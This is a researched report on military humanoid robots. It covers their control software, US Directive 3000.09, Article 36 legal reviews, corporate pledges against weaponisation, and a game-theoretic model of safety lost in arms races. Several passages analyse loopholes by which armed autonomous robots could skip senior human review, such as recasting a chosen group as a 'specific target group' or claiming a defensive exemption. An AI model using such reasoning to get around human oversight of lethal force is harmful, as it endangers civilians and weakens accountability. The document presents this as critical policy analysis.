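# Military humanoid robots and why governments loosen AI safety rules for defence

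## Military humanoids and the rules that restrain them

A humanoid robot has legs, arms and hands arranged like a person's, so that it can use places and tools made for people. The main alternative in military use is the ground robot, an uncrewed land vehicle on wheels, tracks or four legs. The argument for the human shape is that an army's vehicles, weapons and buildings already fit the human body. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine who co-founded the American robot maker Foundation Future Industries, says a humanoid should be able to get into a Humvee, pick up an M4 rifle and stand behind a heavy machine gun. LeBlanc sells such robots, and they are still learning to do these things. But Semafor reported that the Pentagon has signed a $24 million deal with his company, which has begun tests in Ukraine.

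While armies test humanoid robots, some governments have been loosening their safety restrictions on military AI. A safety restriction is any rule, review, contract term or technical limit meant to keep an AI system or robot from causing harm. Much of the loosening concerned AI models or weapons policy in general, so it affects a humanoid only if the robot runs one of those models or counts as a weapon covered by the policy.

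### The parts of a humanoid

Foundation's Phantom MK-1 is about 175 centimetres tall, weighs about 79 kilograms and can carry about 20 kilograms, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). TechCentral.ie reports that the robot's upper torso holds the computers, cameras, other sensors and batteries, and its lower body holds the actuators and balancing system that let it climb stairs.

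A humanoid needs many actuators, the motors and gears that move its joints. The Unitree G1, a Chinese robot, has 29 joints in its body, and one type of hand adds 12 more on each side. These figures come from *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test in which a G1 has to climb a stepladder and change a light bulb. The G1's sensors include a camera and a laser scanner in the head, a motion sensor in the body and a gauge of each joint's angle. Its feet have no sensors, so software estimates from the strain at the ankles whether a foot is touching anything.

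The battery limits everything else. Motors and computer chips use most of the power, and a humanoid, unlike a wheeled robot, uses energy just to stand still (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, *Humanoid Factors*, 2026). A bigger AI model drains the battery faster and produces more heat. The humanoid in *Fauna Sprout* (2026), which is 107 centimetres tall and suitable only for indoor use, runs for 3 to 3.5 hours on a charge. Power also affects safety. A humanoid that loses power falls over unless brakes lock its joints, whereas a wheeled robot usually just stops. An emergency stop that only cuts the motors can therefore drop a 79-kilogram robot on whoever is next to it.

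The software usually comes in layers. At the top is an AI model of a type called vision-language-action: it takes in camera images and an instruction in words and puts out movement commands. The one that Bushuyeu and colleagues used, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, does not drive the legs. It sends arm positions straight to the arms, and it sends walking, height and torso commands to a separate program, the whole-body controller, which works out the leg and waist movements 50 times a second. At the bottom, each joint's motor drive computes a turning force:

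$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{cmd}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $q_{\text{cmd}}$ the angle the software has commanded and $\dot{q}$ the joint's turning speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the commanded angle like a spring of stiffness $K_p$, and the second, with damping $K_d$, keeps it from overshooting. Nothing at this level depends on who or what is in the room, which affects the robot's movements only through higher levels of control, mostly the AI model.

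Some developers replace the layers with a single model. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns a spoken-language command and the robot's sense of its own body directly into low-level movements, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers both designs. The difference probably matters to safety testers, because in a layered design an engineer can read the commands between the AI model and the legs and block some of them. With a single model, there are no commands to intercept before the final motor commands.

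### From remote control to full autonomy

Soldiers who want to search a house without going through the door first could send in a humanoid robot. At one extreme they would use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. Even teleoperation is partly automatic on a humanoid, because nobody can balance a pair of legs by hand. In the recordings that Bushuyeu and colleagues made, a person in a virtual-reality headset moves the robot's arms while software controls its legs. A soldier outside the house would steer the robot to the door and open it by moving their own arm.

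With more autonomy, the soldier gives an instruction instead, such as "check the room on the left", and the AI model and controller carry it out. With full autonomy, a commander assigns the house, and the software picks the route, opens the doors and chooses where to look. Autonomy appeals to militaries because thick walls and enemy jamming cut radio links, and a teleoperated robot is useless without a link.

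None of this involves a weapon yet. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, states in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon system autonomous. A robot could cross the whole house by itself and still fire only when a person pressed the trigger. The ICRC treats a landmine, which never moves, as a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

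With a human in the loop, an armed robot attacks only if a person watching its video starts the attack. With a human on the loop, the robot starts the attack itself, while a person watches and can stop it. This safeguard depends on the person having time to intervene. If the software fires half a second after the camera detects someone, the person can only watch. Foundation says that people will make the final decision to fire its robots' weapons. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

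### Carrying supplies and carrying a rifle

A humanoid that carries water and ammunition boxes can fall on someone, crush a hand or break down on a road where people need it. Factories deal with the same problems in their robots through engineering and testing. A humanoid that carries a rifle can also shoot the wrong person, so the law on killing in war applies to it.

A humanoid used for logistics may be easy to turn into a weapon. Foundation ran logistics trials in Ukraine and expects to begin testing weapons on its robots as early as 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Arming a tracked vehicle takes a gun mount and some wiring, but a humanoid with good hands might need only a software update and a rifle, which is roughly how LeBlanc pitches the robots. Such hands do not exist yet, and LeBlanc names them as one of the biggest hardware advances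 still to come. A rule that applies only to robots sold as weapons could therefore miss a humanoid that is armed later.

### Four layers of restriction

The outermost layer is the law of war, three of whose principles govern any attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong. The house is a hard case for all three, because the people inside may be fighters, a family or both, and a fighter who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC reads the law as requiring anyone who activates an autonomous weapon to make sure in advance that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and time in which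 it is active.

The law of war also includes a duty to check weapons before use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. States can choose who does the review, such as a standing committee or a single official, and they usually keep the results secret.

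Whether a humanoid needs a review depends on its job. "Means of warfare" covers non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. According to Buchan, the term includes a system that gathers information for choosing targets, but not one that only helps with navigation. So the armed robot certainly needs a review, as does a scout that looks for people to shoot at, but the water carrier probably doesn't. The scout may not need one in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

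Lawyers also disagree about when updates require a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, whereas Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. If a robot's maker keeps retraining the AI model that controls it, how often Buchan's rule requires a new review would depend largely on what counts as material. Buchan adds that good test results may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain how the model produced them. A reviewer who isn't satisfied can attach conditions, such as direct human control at all times.

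States change this layer by treaty, which takes many years. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and delegations still disagreed sharply when a session closed in Geneva on 6 March 2026, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts. But a single state can start neglecting its own reviews at any time, and outsiders may never find out.

Each state also has its own weapons policy, which ranks below the treaties. The American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which does not cover unarmed platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A president or defence minister can rewrite such a policy in months. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the defence secretary 90 days to update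 the directive and to order yearly reviews after that. By law, the secretary must notify Congress of a change within 30 days but does not need its consent.

The layer of civilian product safety and AI law includes technical standards such as ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, for industrial robots and robots that work beside people. Liu and colleagues think the existing standards do not fully cover humanoids. Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies usually take several years to make these rules. Many civilian laws contain a defence exemption, a clause that excludes military uses, so this layer may not bind an army at all. It can still help soldiers indirectly, because a company that builds one dual-use robot (one with both civilian and military uses) may well leave the civilian safety features in the military version.

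The last layer is the supplier's usage policy, its own rules on what customers may do with its AI or robots. The company can change this policy quickly, and a government that can't change it directly can pressure the company to do so. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology of the American AI company Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The June memorandum then barred suppliers from withdrawing an AI model from military use on their own, as reported in The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. That dispute was about AI models, but a robot maker whose usage policy forbids customers to arm its humanoids could face the same pressure.

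### Ways to loosen a restriction

Governments have several ways to loosen a restriction, and only some of them change the text of a rule. The examples here are invented.

- Repeal: a defence ministry deletes its rule that a person must approve every shot an armed humanoid fires.
- Exemption: a parliament requires an emergency stop on all humanoids and adds that the army's need none.
- Waiver: the rule stays, but a deputy minister lets one brigade skip it for six months because the war is going badly.
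- Faster review: lawyers who had 90 days to examine an armed robot now have ten.
- Contract terms: an army renews its software licence, and the new version no longer forbids use in weapons.
- Cuts to enforcers: the office that tests robots keeps all its duties and loses half its engineers.

Cuts to the bodies that enforce the rules are the hardest to spot from outside, because the text of the rules doesn't change. Waivers are nearly as hard to spot unless someone has to report them. In the United States, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives a requirement of Directive 3000.09.

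### Telling a delay from a protection

Loosening a safety rule can be justified, because some reviews only repeat earlier ones, and soldiers have to enter buildings first while a useful robot awaits approval. To tell whether a loosened rule was a protection or a useless delay, it helps to ask what harm it prevented, who bears the risk now, and what replaces it.

A real example concerns weapons against drones, not humanoids. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 to get such weapons to troops faster. Under the memo, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The original review still stands, and if it was sound, repeating it prevented very little harm. The change therefore adds little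 risk and looks like the removal of a delay.

The memo also says that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. That may be enough time to review a radio jammer, but it seems too short for a weapon that picks targets with an AI model nobody can fully explain. If the lawyers miss something, the people near the weapon bear the risk. Rejecting a request has also become more work, because the official must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Whether a similar deadline for armed humanoids would be dangerous depends on whether a reviewer could still pause it and refuse approval.

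Arguments about saving soldiers' lives tend to leave out who bears the risk. If an army drops the rule that a person must approve each shot, its soldiers can stay further from the house, but the family inside is in more danger. Whether that trade is acceptable depends a lot on what replaces the rule. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to confine the rest to places without civilians, with limits on how long and how widely they operate. If an army replaced the approval rule with a strict ban on using the robot anywhere near civilians, it would keep much of the protection, at least for civilians. If it only promised "responsible use", the family would lose nearly all of that protection.

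## Defence-funded humanoids and the first limits, 2011 to 2023

The Pentagon paid for its first humanoid robots to test clothing, not to fight. PETMAN, short for Protection Ensemble Test Mannequin, was a walking mannequin designed to show whether a chemical protection suit still keeps poison out when the wearer bends and runs. Testing this on a soldier would have been too dangerous. A National Research Council committee examined the plan in *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008) and concluded that most of the requirements were feasible one at a time, but that nobody could yet meet all of them in one machine.

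Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, unveiled a walking version of its PETMAN humanoid in November 2011. It copied soldiers' movements and simulated breathing, as Yirka (2011) explained in *Makers of infamous BigDog robot unveil human version*. Inside a protective suit, PETMAN controlled its own temperature and humidity, sweated, and did calisthenics in the presence of chemical warfare agents, according to Dittmar's *Firefighting Technology*. Sensors in its skin detected anything that leaked through the suit. Boston Dynamics later based its better-known humanoid, Atlas, on the same design.

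The US Navy wanted a humanoid that could fight fires below deck. According to R&D World's *Naval Research Lab to build robot for shipboard firefighting*, Navy scientists chose the human shape because ships are laid out for people, and because it might have "other potential warfighting applications". Researchers at Virginia Tech built the robot, SAFFiR (Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot). It was 178 centimetres tall, weighed 65 kilograms and had thermal cameras and a laser scanner to find its way through smoke.

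SAFFiR had a major test in November 2014 on a decommissioned ship in Alabama. Robohub's *Virginia Tech students demo firefighting humanoid robot on US Navy ship* reports that the robot walked down a narrow hallway whose floor had buckled in earlier test fires, stopped near a sailor, turned and located a fire behind a door. Once the door was open, it sprayed the flames with a hose. The five-minute demonstration took four years to prepare, and Navy funding had reached $4.5 million. Although its name includes the word "autonomous", SAFFiR took its instructions from researchers at a console, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Making Sailors 'SAFFiR'* (2015). gCaptain's *Scientists unveil shipboard firefighting robot* reports that it also drew its power through a cable.

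### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a much larger test of humanoids between 2012 and 2015. The idea came from the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where radiation kept people from reaching valves that needed to be opened. At the finals in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to do eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The robots carried their own power, and the organisers deliberately degraded the radio link, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). Operators therefore could not steer every movement.

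Of the 23 teams, three completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015), and earned its team $2 million. DRC-Hubo had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll, which was faster and more stable than walking, according to Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*. The third-placed robot, CHIMP, had tracks on its arms and legs. Both robots still needed legs for the stairs, but they rolled whenever they could, which weakens the claim that a robot in a human environment needs to walk like a human.

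Most of the public remembers the DARPA Robotics Challenge for its falls. Knight's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (2015) reports that some of the world's most advanced rescue robots could not manage a doorknob. Several teams used Atlas, which, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, was too top-heavy and had arms too weak to get up reliably after a fall. At the 2013 trials, tethers had caught the robots before they hit the ground. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* says that the robots still relied heavily on human remote control, so even the successful runs are weak evidence of autonomy.

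Operators caused many of the failures at the finals, although debates about armed robots usually treat the human in the loop as the safeguard. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a run in which an operator triggered the wrong motion. The robot then got tangled in debris, a situation the crew had never practised, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it. According to ASME's lessons, better ways for people and robots to work together were the most cost-effective thing to study.

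Four years later, walking was still unreliable. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports on a trial of the robot for dealing with homemade bombs. Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded, 10 ended in falls and 4 left the robot in a stance it could not walk out of. Faulty force readings caused six of the failures, and four of the falls happened because the robot stubbed its toe on cinder blocks. Even in the best runs, the robot spent half its time standing still while the operator worked out what to do. A bomb squad could not have relied on the robot as tested, although the team fixed the causes it had found.

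### FEDOR's pistols and Google's contracts

Russia's FEDOR also began as a rescue robot. A state research fund often compared with DARPA paid for it, and an operator in a sensor suit could make the robot copy their movements. In April 2017 Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, posted a video of FEDOR firing a pistol from each hand at a row of targets. He said that shooting practice taught the robot to set priorities and decide quickly, and that Russia was building artificial intelligence, not a Terminator. The video showed that a humanoid's hands could work a trigger, but not who or what chose the targets. The robot also stood still while it fired, which avoided most of the problems that had toppled robots in California. FEDOR's best-known later job was a trip to the International Space Station in 2019.

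Google briefly owned the most advanced humanoid in the United States, but was wary of military work. When it bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, it said that it would honour the firm's existing military contracts, which included supplying Atlas robots for the DARPA challenge, but that it did not plan to become a military contractor itself. Google had also bought Schaft, a Japanese company whose humanoid won the challenge's 2013 trials. Schaft gave up its DARPA funding and then withdrew from the contest.

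This was a business decision, not based on any published rule, and it lasted only while Google owned the robots. Google agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese company SoftBank in 2017, a year before Google adopted any written principles on AI and weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon wrote rules for weapons with some autonomy before any of these robots could have usefully carried one. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The version described here is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which President Trump ordered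 the defence secretary to update in 2026.

The directive allows autonomous weapons, though lethal ones aimed at people need special permission from officials. Many people believe that it bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, an understandable mistake because the need for permission can look like a ban from outside. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy*, for instance, describes the 2012 text as requiring a human always "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that text, called this "a common misconception" in Freedberg's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019). Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*.

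The directive covers armed systems from design to use, but only within the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive also excludes mines and cyber weapons.

The directive otherwise classifies weapons by who selects the target. In a semi-autonomous weapon, which has a human in the loop, an operator selects each target or "specific target group", and the machine may do the rest, including finding and tracking candidates and timing the shot. The directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised", but still counts it as autonomous.

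A specific target group must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than enemy tanks in general. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new text, because without it a commander could "select" every tank in a country and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

**Human judgment.** The directive requires that all these weapons be designed to leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It adds that judgment here means broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control. A commander who sends a robot into an emptied factory for 20 minutes, after checking that no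 civilians are left, has arguably exercised judgment over every shot it fires. Human Rights Watch objects that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what counts as appropriate or who decides. That seems right, and it makes it hard to use the phrase to show that a particular weapon breaks the policy.

The testing duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must check the hardware and software and run realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. They need "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or go back to the operator for input. Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour. If a software update changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again to make sure the critical safety features still work. For a humanoid whose maker retrains its AI model every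 few weeks, that could mean almost constant testing.

The Pentagon accepts that some mistakes will happen. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum reliability thresholds.

**Senior review.** Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, meaning operational use. Formal development starts roughly when a programme moves from early prototypes to engineering a finished weapon. At that stage, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks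 in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials make the same checks using test results, training and a completed legal review.

According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. The definition of fielding also leaves out tests and exercises. An army could therefore test an armed humanoid prototype for quite some time before needing either approval from the senior review.

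**Exemptions.** Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although the testing duties still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets and never people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit to objects;
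- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define "urgent" or set a time limit. But the waiver covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive require testing and, separately, require the armed services to have lawyers review each weapon, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still go through both.

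### The review that nobody had needed

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. But when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official told them he couldn't comment on individual systems.

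The 2019 statement may have a more mundane explanation. Scharre notes that the 2012 text didn't require anyone developing a weapon to consider whether it needed the review, and that it wasn't clear whom to ask. The rule may therefore have rarely been applied. Since 2023, developers must record why a weapon is exempt, and a working group advises them on whether they need the review. Congress has also asked for a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. These changes should make it harder for a weapon to miss the review by accident.

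### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", and most of the structure stayed the same. Several details changed, but not all in the same direction.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
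| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons on site, defending crewed bases and platforms | Also weapons linked by network from elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Modified weapons | No guidance on which changes need a new review | New review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| AI | No specific rules | Must follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles |
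| Request for a waiver | Three officials, and never for the legal review | Any one of four officials, with no stated exception for the legal review |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets | No such clause |

The area limit and the rule on modified weapons are real restrictions. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits of time or place. But the wider exemptions for defensive weapons loosen the policy. Under the 2012 text, the operator of an exempt weapon had to be near enough to switch it off by hand. The operator may now be far away and depend on a network. This change could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also lead to deaths if the weapon malfunctions, as American Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003, and nobody is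 there to stop it.

The missing clause on lost radio links is probably less alarming than it sounds. A robot designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would still need the senior review under the 2023 text. However, the text no longer explicitly requires designers to guard against this happening by accident, which now falls under the general duty to minimise failures.

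Human Rights Watch also argues that the revision narrowed the definition of an "unintended engagement", so that damage to civilian infrastructure might no longer count. This criticism is weaker than its others, because both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage. Its complaint about "sufficient confidence" is stronger, and Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer. But no test can ensure that a machine will work in every battle, so testers could not have met the old standard.

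Perhaps the biggest change was that the review became usable. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", who now knew which conditions they had to meet. People who worry about American forces falling behind would welcome that, unlike supporters of a ban. People who want to speed up military AI also have less reason to attack the directive, since the 2023 version already removed much of the confusion that slowed programmes down.

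### Three humanoids under the directive

Nobody has published a senior review of an armed humanoid, so the following cases are invented. They apply the 2023 text to robots that could plausibly exist.

A soldier in a headset could operate a humanoid armed with a rifle remotely, aiming through its cameras and pulling the trigger while software keeps it on its feet. The directive covers remotely operated armed platforms, but this robot counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review because the operator selects every target. That would still be true if software drew a box around each person it detected, provided the soldier still chose the target. The developer has to test the robot, train its operators, get a legal review and record the reason for the exemption. The robot would lose the exemption if the developer added a mode in which it returns fire by itself when jamming cuts the link.

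A humanoid sentry at the gate of a base might pick its own targets while a guard watches a screen and can stop it. It fits the exemption for defensive weapons if it fires only at drones attacking the base, but it needs both senior approvals if it can fire at a person climbing the fence, however closely the guard watches. The Pentagon could avoid the review by having the sentry point out each intruder and wait for the guard to select one, which would make it semi-autonomous. Whether that is safer depends on how long the guard has to decide and how often the software is wrong.

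The hardest case is a humanoid that clears rooms alone. A commander assigns it a house, and it decides whom to shoot. Because it is an autonomous weapon that targets people, no exemption applies, and the officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. They would have to believe that the robot can tell a fighter from a frightened resident and that it stops when someone surrenders. The limits on time and area would be easier to meet, since the robot works in one house on one mission. If the officials were satisfied, the directive would let the Army field the robot. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive their review.

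There may be a way round even this. Suppose the commander watches four gunmen run into the house and orders the robot to attack those four. The commander might argue that a person has selected a specific target group, which would make the robot semi-autonomous. An order to attack "anyone armed in the house" should fail that test because it describes a class of people, but "those four" might pass. The robot would then have to recognise the same four people in a dark room, a problem the directive addresses through testing rather than the senior review.

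The directive does not cover an unarmed humanoid that carries supplies. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, described to Breaking Defense how a similar robot dog could be given an autonomous cannon without senior approval. Because the enemy could attack the dog, the cannon would be exempt as a weapon "defending" an uncrewed vehicle, and in enemy territory almost any weapon fits that description. The cannon is allowed to target only objects, but these include tanks, which usually have people in them. It is unclear whether a humanoid counts as a vehicle, but a Pentagon lawyer who wanted the exemption could make a decent case that it does.

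### Voluntary limits, 2018 to 2022

Around the same time, companies and the Pentagon adopted limits that no legislature required. Google adopted its limits after staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017 that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google announced in June 2018 that it would let the contract expire, and published its AI principles a few days later.

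The principles committed Google not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. They also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and uses that breach widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Under these principles, Google could not have supplied the AI for a humanoid rifleman, but it probably could have for one that carries stretchers. Whether it could have for one that carries ammunition to a machine gun crew would have depended on how the principles were interpreted.

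Google's own managers interpreted its AI principles. Employees could protest, as they had successfully done over Project Maven, but nobody outside the company could sue it for breaking a principle. Google could also change the principles at any time, and it dropped the weapons commitment in 2025.

The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. They bind the department's own staff:

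- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology, and its methods and data can be audited.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

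The last principle matters most for humanoids, but it is harder to satisfy than it sounds because a robot may fall over holding a loaded rifle when someone switches it off. Traceability is also a problem when a single AI model runs the whole robot.

At first, only the Pentagon's internal chain of command enforced the principles. The 2023 directive strengthened them somewhat by requiring officials who conduct a senior review to check that there are plans for making an AI weapon comply. Weapons exempt from the review must also comply, but without that check. The principles do not forbid any particular weapon, and a defence secretary could replace them with another memorandum.

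The pledge that dealt most directly with robots came in October 2022, when Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. Agility and Boston Dynamics were developing humanoids at the time, and Unitree, a Chinese company then known mostly for robot dogs, began selling humanoids soon afterwards.

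Armed robot dogs were the immediate worry. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had shown one with a sniper rifle at an Army trade fair a year earlier. In a video that circulated in July 2022, a robot dog that looked like a Unitree model fired a submachine gun that a buyer had apparently fitted. The pledge could do little about such a case, because a company can refuse a sale, stop servicing a robot or withhold software updates, but it can't easily take back a robot it has already sold.

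The letter set up no inspector or penalty, so enforcement depended on each company's sales terms and its fear of bad publicity. The signers also said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, and they remained free to sell unarmed robots to armies. The distinction between armed and unarmed robots is hardest to maintain for a humanoid built to handle ordinary tools, because the customer may not need to modify it before giving it a gun.

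## Why a state would drop restrictions, in theory and evidence since 2013

Testing, legal review and human approval all take time, and a government that feels threatened may decide it can't spare that time. Four worries recur in the case for military robots: a rival may field them first, soldiers are dying in jobs that a robot could do, the army can't find enough recruits, and jamming cuts the radio link between a robot and its operator. All four are reasons to buy robots, but they aren't necessarily reasons to loosen a safety restriction, and for some the connection is rather weak.

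### Fear of a faster rival

The people who sell humanoids make this argument most openly. LeBlanc told CBN that it makes little sense to hold off if "your adversaries are still going to invest in this technology". Eric Trump, a son of the US president, has invested in LeBlanc's company, Foundation, and is its chief strategy adviser. He said "We must win this race" in an interview reported by the radio station WIBC. Both men have a financial interest in this argument, though it may still be correct.

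Suppose two armies are each developing an armed humanoid, and each could spend another year testing it. An army that tests while its enemy doesn't may have to fight robots without having any of its own, so each may skip the tests. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each army does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had tested.

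The amount of safety lost in a race should depend on how close the rivals are and how much they would hate to lose to each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a deliberately simple model. They were writing about a race to build the first truly powerful AI, but thought the model could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

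Each team in the model has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so safety slows it down, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to the loser, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At $e = 0$ a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

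Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can let it win, which is worth $(1-e)s$ to the follower on average. Or the follower can choose a safety level just below $s - \Delta$, win the race itself, and get a value of almost $s - \Delta$. Undercutting the leader pays if

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

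The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it. It therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or complete safety if its lead is at least $e$, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which would be worth nearly 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. The risk falls because the teams mind losing less, since their ability to build AI hasn't changed.

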